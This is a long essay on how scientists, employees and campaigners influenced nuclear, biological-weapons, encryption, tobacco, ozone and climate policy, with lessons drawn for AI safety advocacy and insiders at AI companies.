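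Even people outside the atomic programme had reason to worry about the new rules. Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, used published sources to write a book about how it worked. Their draft described implosion, the still-secret method used in the Nagasaki bomb. According to *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012), they agreed to cut the section after the War Department threatened to tell their publisher that it objected. The 1946 act increased the risk to such authors because it covered "all data" about making atomic weapons, without making clear whether that included facts people had worked out for themselves. A similar law for AI could stop independent researchers from publishing how a model fails, even if no company had told them a secret.

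The scientists won civilian control, but failed to get the openness and international control they also wanted, and the new civilian commission went on to build far more powerful weapons. Their timing helped them, because Congress had not yet settled what to do about the bomb and the public was in awe of the people who had made it. AI researchers had some of the same authority when they began to warn about AI. But AI companies, unlike the army, have shareholders and can pay lobbyists and fund candidates to answer their own former staff.

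### Advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of August 1949, Teller and others pressed for a hydrogen bomb, which was expected to be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs dropped on Japan. The civilian commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start an all-out programme. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against the weapon about as strongly as insiders could.

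None of the eight members present supported the programme. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and believed that American instruments could probably detect a Soviet test even without inspectors. All eight recommended releasing enough information for the government to explain its decision in public. They called for more battlefield atomic weapons in the same report, and did not ask for disarmament. They thought America's stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb.

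They were trying to persuade people who knew very little. George Kennan, the senior State Department adviser on the question, never knew how many atomic bombs the United States had, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. The public didn't know there was a question until 1 November, when Senator Edwin Johnson, while defending secrecy on television, blurted out that scientists were longing to reveal work on a bomb a thousand times as powerful as Nagasaki's.

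This publicity seems to have helped the bomb's supporters. Wellerstein (2021), in *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold*, reports that Congress and the public strongly favoured building it. Truman told David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, that the excitement had left him no alternative but to go ahead, though he may have been offering a polite excuse for rejecting Lilienthal's advice. Still, the leak suggests that an informed public won't necessarily side with restraint, especially soon after a rival's breakthrough.

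Truman announced his decision to continue work on the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950 and ordered officials to release nothing further about it without his approval. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) concludes that neither the scientists who supported the bomb nor those who opposed it swayed Truman or his secretary of state, Dean Acheson. It also rejects the usual story of two fixed camps. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence each changed sides at least once, and opposition faded after Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Fermi, Rabi and Hans Bethe, who had all opposed the bomb, then worked on it.

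Oppenheimer's opposition was later used against him. In 1954 the commission declared him a security risk and withdrew his clearance, which ended his career as a government adviser. The decision gave other advisers another reason to keep quiet to preserve their influence, which Thomson called the effectiveness trap. Purges can also hurt the government that carries them out. *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* (Rehman, 2025) describes how the United States falsely accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of spying and expelled him in 1955. Qian went on to found China's missile programme.

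Herbert York, who had run a hydrogen bomb laboratory, later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled committee's advice was basically correct. The committee failed because it had no leverage, even though its arguments were good. Scientists who refused to help could slow the project, but others were willing to do the work. An AI company's safety advisers are in a similar position when a competitor announces a more powerful model, except that they might find allies among customers, investors or legislators. Fermi and Rabi's proposal is harder to copy for AI because a new model leaves no trace like the radioactive debris that a hydrogen bomb test scatters around the world. Inspectors could, however, count the chips and measure the electricity used in the data centre that trained the model.

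### Races against rivals who weren't running

Fear of falling behind a rival led scientists to join the atomic bomb project and helped defeat those who opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The fear was not always justified. Germany decided against a full-scale atomic bomb programme in June 1942, partly because officials did not expect it to produce a weapon in time to affect the war, but American scientists kept working towards a bomb for three more years.

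Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He resigned, and was the only scientist to leave the project for that reason. Officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why, so his departure had no visible effect on the work, although his colleagues soon learned the same about Germany.

The United States made a similar mistake about missiles. In the late 1950s the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by about 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked seventy-hour weeks on how to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, while the United States had about forty. Ellsberg came to think his security clearances had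 misled him, because the secret estimates that made him feel well informed were wrong.

Some people in the AI safety movement argue that intelligent, well-meaning experts persuaded the United States to rush to build the atomic bomb when no other country was rushing, and so brought it into the world sooner. They think the bomb might otherwise have arrived up to a decade later, perhaps after Stalin's death in 1953, when countries might have found it easier to agree on controls. People who join an AI company to beat a reckless competitor or China could be repeating the mistake.

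The dates in that argument are guesses, and the scientists of 1939 had good reason to fear Germany, where chemists had just discovered nuclear fission. Intelligence agencies also underestimate rivals. American officials thought the Soviet Union would need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four years. AI companies can judge their competitors better than the Manhattan Project could, because they can try one another's products, but they know much less about unreleased models and secret government programmes. Even if a race is real, going faster may not make anyone safer, as opponents of the hydrogen bomb argued.

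Rotblat had more influence after he left. In 1955 he helped launch a manifesto against nuclear war by the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and two years later he helped start the Pugwash conferences, where Western and Soviet scientists discussed arms control in private. Several of these scientists advised their governments, so Rotblat, who had resigned in protest, ended up running one of the main channels between insiders on the two sides.

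### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

Pugwash discussions were only one of several pressures that helped lead to the first important nuclear treaty. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat and killed a member of its crew. Scientists outside the government then began to document fallout in the United States. A group in St. Louis collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance that reached children through milk. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day strike for peace.

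Insiders worked on a different obstacle: the government would not sign a ban that the Soviet Union could secretly break. In 1958, official scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out how to detect tests. They made good progress on detecting explosions in the air, but underground tests were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. By early 1963, the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

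The two governments and Britain settled that August for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but left underground tests legal. To get the support of his military chiefs, President Kennedy also promised a vigorous programme of underground testing. The deal ended most of the fallout but did not end the arms race.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave more credit for the 1963 test ban treaty to Linus Pauling and the women's and peace groups than to arms control specialists inside the government. His testimony is useful because an insider had little reason to flatter protesters. But the protesters could not have told negotiators which tests instruments could detect, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made both Kennedy and Khrushchev keener on an agreement.

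Protest groups shrank after the treaty, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years. The groups' decline is a real example of campaigners losing strength after a concession, which was described earlier with invented numbers. Most of their supporters had wanted radioactive fallout out of their children's milk, and they got that. The campaigners who wanted disarmament lost supporters they could not easily win back. An AI agreement that dealt with the most visible harms, such as chatbots that endanger teenagers, could similarly take supporters away from campaigns about loss of control.

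### Why advisers needed an audience

The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel examined several such disputes in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). They argued that confidential advice suits the officials who receive it, because an official can announce that the best experts have studied a project without revealing what they concluded. Advisers who object can do nothing more unless they are willing to take the argument to Congress and the public.

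The American supersonic airliner is one of their clearest examples. In 1969 a panel of White House advisers led by the physicist Richard Garwin recommended that the government stop funding the aircraft. The Nixon administration kept the report confidential and asked Congress for more money. Garwin then testified against the airliner as a private citizen, alongside environmental groups that objected to its noise. Congress ended the funding in 1971. The government had had the panel's advice for two years, but the advice had more influence once it reached members of Congress, who could vote against the project.

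In January 1967 President Johnson asked his current and former science advisers whether a system to shoot down Soviet missiles would work, and they told him it would not. Under pressure from Congress and the military, his administration decided to build a smaller one anyway. The next year Garwin and Bethe explained the system's weaknesses in *Scientific American*. The army chose sites for nuclear-armed interceptors near Chicago, Seattle and Boston. Suburban residents protested, and local physicists helped them understand the plans.

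In 1969 President Nixon moved the system away from the cities. The Senate came within one vote of stopping it, and a 1972 treaty limited each superpower to two sites. Many residents cared less about nuclear strategy than about having nuclear weapons near their homes, but their objections gave the scientists' arguments a political weight that private advice had lacked. Local objections to data centres could help opponents of AI in the same way.

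Garwin and Bethe look less independent in *Strange Stability*, a newer history by Benjamin Wilson. The book describes experts who advised the government and argued for arms control in public while they worked privately for weapons makers. J. Nathan Matias (2026), in an essay also called *Strange Stability*, recounts Wilson's finding that Garwin and Bethe first submitted a draft that supported the weapon. The magazine's editors steered them towards opposing it. The younger scientists who took them as models didn't know that both men had contracts with weapons makers.

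Matias, who studies the effects of technology on society, thinks debates about AI repeat the pattern. He suspects some well-funded experts of using frightening predictions to gain money and influence, and says people who can define words like "safety" can steer policy. He admits that his own call for independent evaluators is also a financial argument, because somebody would have to pay them. Hidden contracts give the public a reason to ask who pays an AI expert before relying on that expert's reassurance or alarm. They don't make a technical criticism wrong, though, and Garwin and Bethe's criticisms of missile defence held up well.

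### Locks and safer warheads

Some insiders accepted the weapons and tried to make accidents less likely. In late 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with the Los Alamos physicist Harold Agnew. They saw American nuclear bombs loaded on German aircraft. Only one American soldier, armed with a rifle, was there to stop the pilots from launching an unauthorised attack. Agnew asked engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, whether they could build a lock. They produced a device that kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. In 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, over the objections of officers who feared the locks might fail in a war.

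Public protest played almost no part in this, because protesters did not know about the device. The engineers succeeded quickly because the president also wanted tighter control over the weapons.

In the early 1970s Bob Peurifoy, a senior engineer at Sandia, became convinced that a fire or a stray electric current could set off some older warheads. His staff had developed a remedy that combined two kinds of switch. One kept electricity away from the detonators unless it received a unique signal, and the other was designed to fail safely in a fire before the first could break. According to Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013), Peurifoy spent more than fifteen years trying to get these switches into existing weapons, while the armed services preferred to spend the money on new ones.

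In 1990 the dispute reached Congress and the *Washington Post*. The defence secretary soon removed one type of missile that worried Peurifoy from bombers on alert, and an expert panel chosen by Congress endorsed many of his concerns. None of the suspect weapons had exploded before then, so nobody knows whether he prevented a catastrophe. But even a small reduction in the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion may justify spending a career on it.

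Peurifoy's case is the best support in this history for safety researchers who stay inside AI companies, but it also shows how long they might have to wait. A warhead design stays in service for decades, so a repair that comes fifteen years late can still be useful, whereas an AI company may replace its best model within months. Peurifoy also never asked the government to have fewer weapons. An AI researcher who wants better safeguards on a model is in a similar position, but one who wants the company not to train the model at all is closer to Oppenheimer in 1949.

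### Giving up biological weapons

The best result an insider helped achieve was on biological weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, consulted for the government's arms control agency in the summer of 1963. He visited the army's biological weapons centre and asked why the United States wanted to use anthrax. An officer told him that it was cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson concluded that this was a reason to stop, because a rich country with a nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from showing poorer countries and terrorists a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

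Meselson worked both inside and outside government. He helped organise a petition in which about 5,000 scientists asked President Johnson to review the country's policy on chemical and biological weapons, and he briefed journalists and members of Congress. After Nixon's election, Henry Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague, became national security adviser and asked Meselson for papers on the subject. On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. An international treaty banning biological weapons followed in 1972.

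Historians usually give Meselson part of the credit. The defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for a review, and the armed forces had little use for a weapon that acted slowly and could drift back over their own troops. Public anger mattered too. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam was drawing criticism abroad. Giving up biological weapons let Nixon answer some of this criticism while losing little military capability.

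The treaty provided for no inspections, which was a serious weakness. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, at least partly because its leaders assumed the United States was cheating too.

Meselson's argument applies to some uses of AI. A government might agree that it has more to lose than to gain from models that help amateurs make a virus, and companies would lose little revenue by blocking that help. The argument applies poorly to AI as a whole, because generals and companies expect general-purpose AI to be extremely useful, whereas Nixon's generals hardly wanted the biological weapons he gave up.

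### The encryption fights of the 1990s

In the encryption dispute, outsiders defeated a policy that the security agencies wanted badly. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, so that investigators with legal permission could listen in.

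Civil liberties groups gathered tens of thousands of signatures against the Clipper chip, and technology companies doubted that foreign customers would buy telephones that the American government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, was testing a version supplied by the NSA when he found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access. Blaze used insider access to produce evidence for outsiders, and he was free to publish it. Few people bought the telephones, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

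The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a weapon. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose free encryption program had spread abroad, for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student in California, sued for the right to publish his own encryption code, and federal judges agreed that code was a form of speech. American software companies meanwhile complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals. In January 2000 the government removed most of the restrictions.

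Lawsuits, technical criticism and commercial lobbying all pushed in the same direction, so it's hard to say which mattered most. The companies' support was probably essential, because it turned a civil liberties complaint into an argument about American jobs and exports. Encryption was also easy to copy, so the government could not retrieve Zimmermann's program once it was on the internet, even if it punished him.

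The encryption victory is an awkward model for people who want to restrain AI. Campaigners and companies both wanted encryption to spread and the government wanted to limit it, whereas campaigners for strict limits on AI often face the companies and the security agencies together. The case offers more hope when a government wants something that hurts the companies' business, such as secret access to customers' conversations with a chatbot. It also shows that a security agency can keep pursuing its aim in secret after a public defeat. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency had gone on to weaken commercial encryption, partly by influencing the technical standards that companies relied on.

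## What happened when campaigners made deals with other industries?

Cigarette makers, chemical companies and power companies depend on customers, courts and legislatures. Campaigners could turn all three against them, and the companies sometimes offered deals to end the threat. Most of the AI business is still exposed in the same way, so these deals are a closer guide to AI than the history of the atomic bomb is.

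### The tobacco settlement of 1997

By 1997 about forty American states had sued the cigarette makers to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. On 3 April the heads of Philip Morris and RJ Reynolds secretly met state attorneys general and trial lawyers at a hotel in Virginia. Matthew Myers, general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, was the only health campaigner in the room. The negotiators had picked him to speak for the public-health groups, most of which didn't know he was there.

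The settlement, announced that June, would have cost the companies $368.5 billion over 25 years. They accepted regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), limits on advertising, and fines if teenage smoking did not fall by 60% within ten years. In return, they wanted protection from lawsuits. According to Publishers Weekly's 1997 review of *The People vs. Big Tobacco*, a book about the negotiations, the deal would have banned future class actions (suits on behalf of many smokers at once) and limited how much any individual could collect. Only Congress could grant that protection, so the deal needed a federal law.

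Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001) describes two groups of opponents. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, led campaigners who wanted to bankrupt the tobacco industry and thought Washington would weaken any reform. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, would accept a federal law but pressed for a tougher one with higher taxes. Some activists picketed Myers's office with posters that said he was wanted for selling out the public's health.

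Glantz pointed to Mississippi's settlement of its own lawsuit that summer as an alternative. He told CorpWatch in *Dr. Stan Glantz on The Tobacco Settlement* that the state had got a reasonable sum without weakening the FDA or giving anyone immunity.

Senator John McCain turned the national deal into a bill, which his committee approved 19 to 1 and President Clinton supported, according to a Publishers Weekly review of a later book. By then the price had risen to $516 billion, and the companies had reduced their demand for immunity to a yearly cap on payments and some limits on punitive damages. In April 1998 they decided that the bill cost too much for the protection that remained, withdrew their support and paid for a large advertising campaign against it. In June, 57 senators voted to move the bill forward, three fewer than it needed.

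That November the four largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls this a "much watered-down agreement". The settlement ended the use of billboards and cartoon characters in cigarette advertising but gave the FDA no powers, and the states spent most of the money on things other than tobacco control. The FDA had also been trying to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had exceeded them, according to a book review for the Independent Institute.

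Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a friend of Myers, blamed the movement's own leaders as well as the industry. In *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001), he argues that they threw away a historic opportunity, and he is especially critical of Glantz. Shatenstein, reviewing the book in *Tobacco Control*, accepted that Myers meant well but thought Pertschuk had said too little about Myers's decision to go to the first meeting secretly and on his own authority. Former allies felt betrayed and would not follow Myers afterwards.

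Shatenstein's point explains more of the collapse than Pertschuk acknowledged. Myers could offer the companies his own support, but they were paying to end their fight with the whole movement, and he had no authority to promise that. Koop and Kessler had good reasons to ask for more. But nobody on the campaigners' side could decide when the offer was good enough, so their demands kept rising until the companies preferred to fight.

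The collapse of the 1997 tobacco deal may not have been a disaster for public health. The companies raised prices by 45 cents a packet on the day of the state settlement, and smoking among American high school students fell from 36% in 1997 to about 20% in 2009. Lawsuits that the deal would have ended also continued. In one, a Florida class action, the courts eventually threw out a $145 billion award but let thousands of smokers use the jury's findings in their own cases. But the country went without federal regulation of cigarettes for another eleven years.

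### The law Philip Morris wanted

Health groups including Myers's later negotiated a new compromise with Philip Morris, and Congress passed it on 12 June 2009. The bill allowed the FDA to restrict advertising, order changes to ingredients and reduce nicotine, but not to eliminate nicotine or ban cigarettes. Rival companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising and new products would help Philip Morris, which already sold the most.

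*Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) compares the law with earlier bargains. In 1965 the tobacco industry accepted a law requiring health warnings on cigarette packets. That law also overrode state and local controls on cigarette advertising, and the warnings gave the companies a defence in court. In 1970 health advocates and tobacco companies agreed to take cigarette advertisements off television and radio. Broadcasters then no longer had to balance the advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which had influenced viewers more than the advertisements had. Campaigners did best when they made no bargain, as in 1988, when Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights over the industry's vehement opposition.

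The 2009 law undid one of these concessions by letting states regulate cigarette marketing again, but it took away their power to set product standards. It also gave the industry three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. Glantz and colleagues objected that campaigners had settled the main terms years earlier, when they expected Republicans to stay in power. By 2009 the president was sympathetic and a court had found that the companies had broken racketeering law, but the campaigners did not reopen the deal.

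Glantz had fought such deals for years, and Sharon Eubanks had led the government's racketeering case, so they were hardly neutral. Still, their prediction of long delays and lawsuits was a good one. In 2012 an appeals court struck down the FDA's first set of graphic warnings. The law left menthol cigarettes on sale, and the FDA didn't propose banning them until 2022, then withdrew the proposal in January 2025. But the law's broad wording had a benefit that few people foresaw, because it let the FDA extend its authority to electronic cigarettes in 2016, when they had become popular with teenagers. An AI law with similarly broad powers could cover kinds of models that don't exist when it passes, which is a reason to value general authority over a long list of specific rules.

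### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont's change of position on ozone is the most successful case in this section. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, were destroying the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, but argued that regulation should wait for that research.

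In 1975 Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs for its aerosols, announced that it would stop using them. Other large brands followed, and the federal government then banned most remaining aerosol uses. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) shows that the lost sales hurt DuPont's CFC business. American factories had too much capacity, prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, and CFCs became barely profitable. DuPont's chemists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but the company stopped funding the research when the Reagan administration lost interest in further rules. No customer would pay more for a substitute while ordinary CFCs were legal.

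In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had already sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate CFCs, and a settlement obliged the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate them. A DuPont environmental manager concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits, and a year later it supported the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required a 50% cut in CFC production by the end of the century.

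Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise DuPont's financial interest in a treaty. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, few companies had the skill to make them, and a treaty would create customers for them. Unlike American rules, a treaty would also bind DuPont's European competitors. However, the company preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years and still denied that the science justified an immediate reduction.

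DuPont's position changed in March 1988. Early that month the company still saw no need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", as quoted in *Du Pont*, a hostile Greenpeace report. Then an international panel that included a DuPont scientist reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, and in a later account of its role DuPont described itself as responding to rapid advances in science.

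Both explanations are needed. Profit and the threat of American regulation explain why DuPont was willing by 1986 to give up CFCs, but they don't explain the sudden change in March 1988, because prices and likely competitors did not change that month. The new science explains the timing, partly because DuPont's managers knew it would bring stricter rules. In the 1970s, science without those pressures had not been enough.

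Environmental groups also kept campaigning after DuPont became an ally. In 1990, Congress put a windfall profits tax on CFCs. It also scheduled a ban on the most widely used substitute, which damaged ozone too, although DuPont argued against such limits. Countries agreed the same year to end CFC production by 2000, and the ozone layer has since begun to heal.

Maxwell and Briscoe call such alliances coalitions of "the green and the greedy", and advise campaigners to look for companies that would gain from a rule. An AI company with unusually good security might favour strict security standards. But while DuPont could sell refrigerants that did the same job as the old ones, nobody has an equally capable substitute for the most capable AI models. A limit on capability itself would therefore have few natural supporters in the industry.

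### The climate partnership

Four environmental organisations tried to build a coalition like this in advance. In January 2007 they joined ten companies, including DuPont, General Electric, BP America and several electricity producers, to form the US Climate Action Partnership. The members called for a national limit on greenhouse gases through "cap and trade", in which the government issues a shrinking number of permits to pollute and companies can buy and sell them. Their blueprint of January 2009 proposed an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 and free permits to reduce the cost for industry.

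Much of it went into the bill that the House of Representatives passed that June by 219 votes to 212. The bill gave away about 85% of the permits at first and removed some of the EPA's existing power over greenhouse gases. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth opposed it as too weak. Some members of the partnership also worked against it. BP and ConocoPhillips belonged to the American Petroleum Institute, which organised rallies against the bill that summer. Both left the partnership without penalty in February 2010, as did the machinery maker Caterpillar.

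A group of senators tried to draft a climate bill that Republicans could accept. They planned to offer more offshore oil drilling in exchange for votes, but in March 2010 President Obama announced new drilling without asking for anything in return, according to Ryan Lizza's *As the World Burns* (The New Yorker, 2010). In July the Democratic leader gave up on the bill without holding a vote.

The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). She argued that the environmental groups had bargained with executives while Republican politicians and voters were turning against climate policy, and had built no organisation in the states that could push back. Supporters of health reform had faced the same Senate and the same recession, but they had a large grassroots coalition, and their bill became law. Skocpol suggested that a future climate bill should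 send the money from permits directly to citizens, who would then have a reason to defend the policy.

Other explanations put less weight on the campaigners' choices. Daniel Weiss of the Center for American Progress, in *Anatomy of a Senate Climate Bill Death* (2010), pointed to the recession, solid Republican opposition and the need for 60 votes. The climate writer Joseph Romm thought Obama had done far too little to press the Senate. The comparison with health care is also weaker than it looks, because every Democratic senator voted for the health bill, while several from coal and manufacturing states would not support any climate bill.

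Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, in *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), estimated from companies' spending and share prices that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. This suggests that the bill had a real chance and that its opponents got more for their money than the partnership's members did. Skocpol is probably right that campaigners needed voters in the undecided states, though nobody can show that a few years of organising would have won them. The partnership's failure is a reason not to assume that an AI company's endorsement of a bill will bring senators' votes.

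### Polaroid in South Africa

In October 1970, two employees at the Massachusetts headquarters of the camera company Polaroid, chemist Caroline Hunter and photographer Ken Williams, noticed a sample identity card for South Africa's Department of Mines. They found out that the apartheid government was using Polaroid's instant photographs in the passbooks that Black South Africans had to carry. With colleagues, they formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, demanded that the company leave South Africa, and called for a worldwide boycott of its products.

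Polaroid sent a small team of Black and white employees to South Africa, and in January 1971 it announced an "experiment" in which it would stay in the country for a year and then review the results. It would end sales to the government, its South African distributor would raise Black workers' pay and train them for better jobs, and part of the profits would fund Black education. Hunter and Williams rejected the plan and took their case to the United Nations. Williams resigned, and Polaroid fired Hunter.

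Black employees of the distributor got higher pay, and some became supervisors. Polaroid extended the experiment well beyond its first year. But the distributor secretly kept selling film to the government, billing it through a Johannesburg pharmacy. Indrus Naidoo, an anti-apartheid activist who had worked for the distributor after ten years in prison, obtained a copy of a delivery record. The copy reached campaigners in the United States and then the *Boston Globe*, which published the story in November 1977. Polaroid ended its business in South Africa at once.

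The boycott probably cost Polaroid little, since South Africa accounted for less than 1% of its sales and few consumers stopped buying its cameras. The threat to its reputation was much larger, because Polaroid had advertised itself as a progressive employer. The company's promise also helped its critics. "We will not sell to the government" was so clear that a single document could prove a breach, whereas a promise to use its influence for good would have been impossible to check. Even so, it took almost seven years and a leak from inside the distributor to expose the sales, and the South African government kept its passbook system into the 1980s.

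Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on the board of General Motors, drew up a code in 1977 for American companies in South Africa. It required equal pay and desegregated workplaces, and many large companies signed. Sullivan later said the companies should leave if apartheid had not ended by 1987. Because he had set this test in advance, he could say in 1987 that the code had failed to end apartheid, and he called on the companies to leave.

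### What the numbers show about voluntary programmes

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so larger studies are useful. The best-known study is about Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association adopted in 1989, five years after gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Every member had to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce pollution continually but let them choose by how much. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded themselves, and the association had never expelled one for failing to comply.

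*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using data on 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. American plants had to report their toxic chemical releases to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and measured whether each company did better or worse than that from one year to the next.

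Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. After 1990, non-members increased their yearly rate of reduction by about 11 percentage points, and members by less than 2. Total toxic releases from the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large improvements that had nothing to do with membership.

When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the members' slower progress relative to their branch was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The programme may also have drawn attention to the companies that stayed out and pushed them to improve.

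The industry replied, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 it required outside certification for all members. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. The certifiers mainly checked whether a company had the right management system, which a company can have without reducing its pollution.

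Responsible Care did better on safety before certification. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A second method gave a much smaller figure, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Companies may have tried harder on safety because an explosion is expensive for the plant's owner and embarrassing for the rest of the industry, while a gradual release of chemicals mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies behave similarly, voluntary programmes should work better against failures that would ruin the company than against harms that affect other people.

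Results from other industries are mixed. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) reports that, among more than 30,000 firms, those outside voluntary environmental programmes performed 7.7% better than those inside. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that the rigour of a programme's internal rules determined whether its members improved. Even when a programme has clear targets, researchers can disagree about whether it worked. Innes and Sam (2008) describe such a dispute over 33/50, a government programme named after the percentages by which it aimed to cut toxic releases. One team credited it with significant reductions, but another found no effect after allowing for changes that were happening over time anyway.

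### When companies kept their side

The first condition for a deal to hold was a credible threat. *Motivating without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash) concludes that the most effective voluntary programmes depend on community pressure and the possibility of regulation, and that even these programmes usually have small effects. Self-regulation worked unusually well for America's nuclear power companies after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Their industry institute inspected plants, and a government regulator had the power to close them. The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

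The threat does not have to be explicit. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, followed American industrial plants from 1993 to 2003 and found that they kept their promises more often when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, but also when they had promised without a direct threat of punishment. A company that promises under duress may do the minimum. In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, Short suggests that activists can do some of the monitoring themselves. A company's past behaviour helps show how much monitoring it needs. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that a promise to self-police was associated with less accidental pollution at plants with clean records, but not at plants with bad ones.

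The second condition was measurable terms. Governments could count the tonnes of CFCs that a factory produced, but under Responsible Care a company could count using less office paper as "ongoing reduction". AI agreements often resemble the chemical codes, because checking that a company has a safety team or a published policy is much easier than measuring how dangerous its models are. Campaigners can still ask for terms that an outsider could catch a company breaking, such as a fixed period of testing before release or a ban on selling to a named customer.

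The third was a penalty that somebody could impose without starting a new campaign. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that refused to join, so staying out meant losing export markets. The 1998 tobacco settlement was narrow, but the states could enforce it as a contract in court. In 2002 a California judge fined RJ Reynolds $20 million for advertising in magazines with many teenage readers, which the settlement forbade. The environmental groups in the climate partnership had no comparable penalty to use against BP.

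A company may also keep a deal simply because the deal benefits it. Cigarette makers printed the mild warnings required by the 1965 law on their packets for decades, and cited them in their defense when smokers sued.

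## What can employees change from inside an AI company?

Two employees started the campaign against Polaroid, and a document from inside its South African distributor ended it. Staff at AI companies are at least as well placed to notice a broken promise, because they work with models before the public sees them. Few other people can do their jobs, so managers have some reason to listen when they complain. But managers can fire them, and many employees own shares that gain value as the company grows.

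### Ten worried people in a careless company

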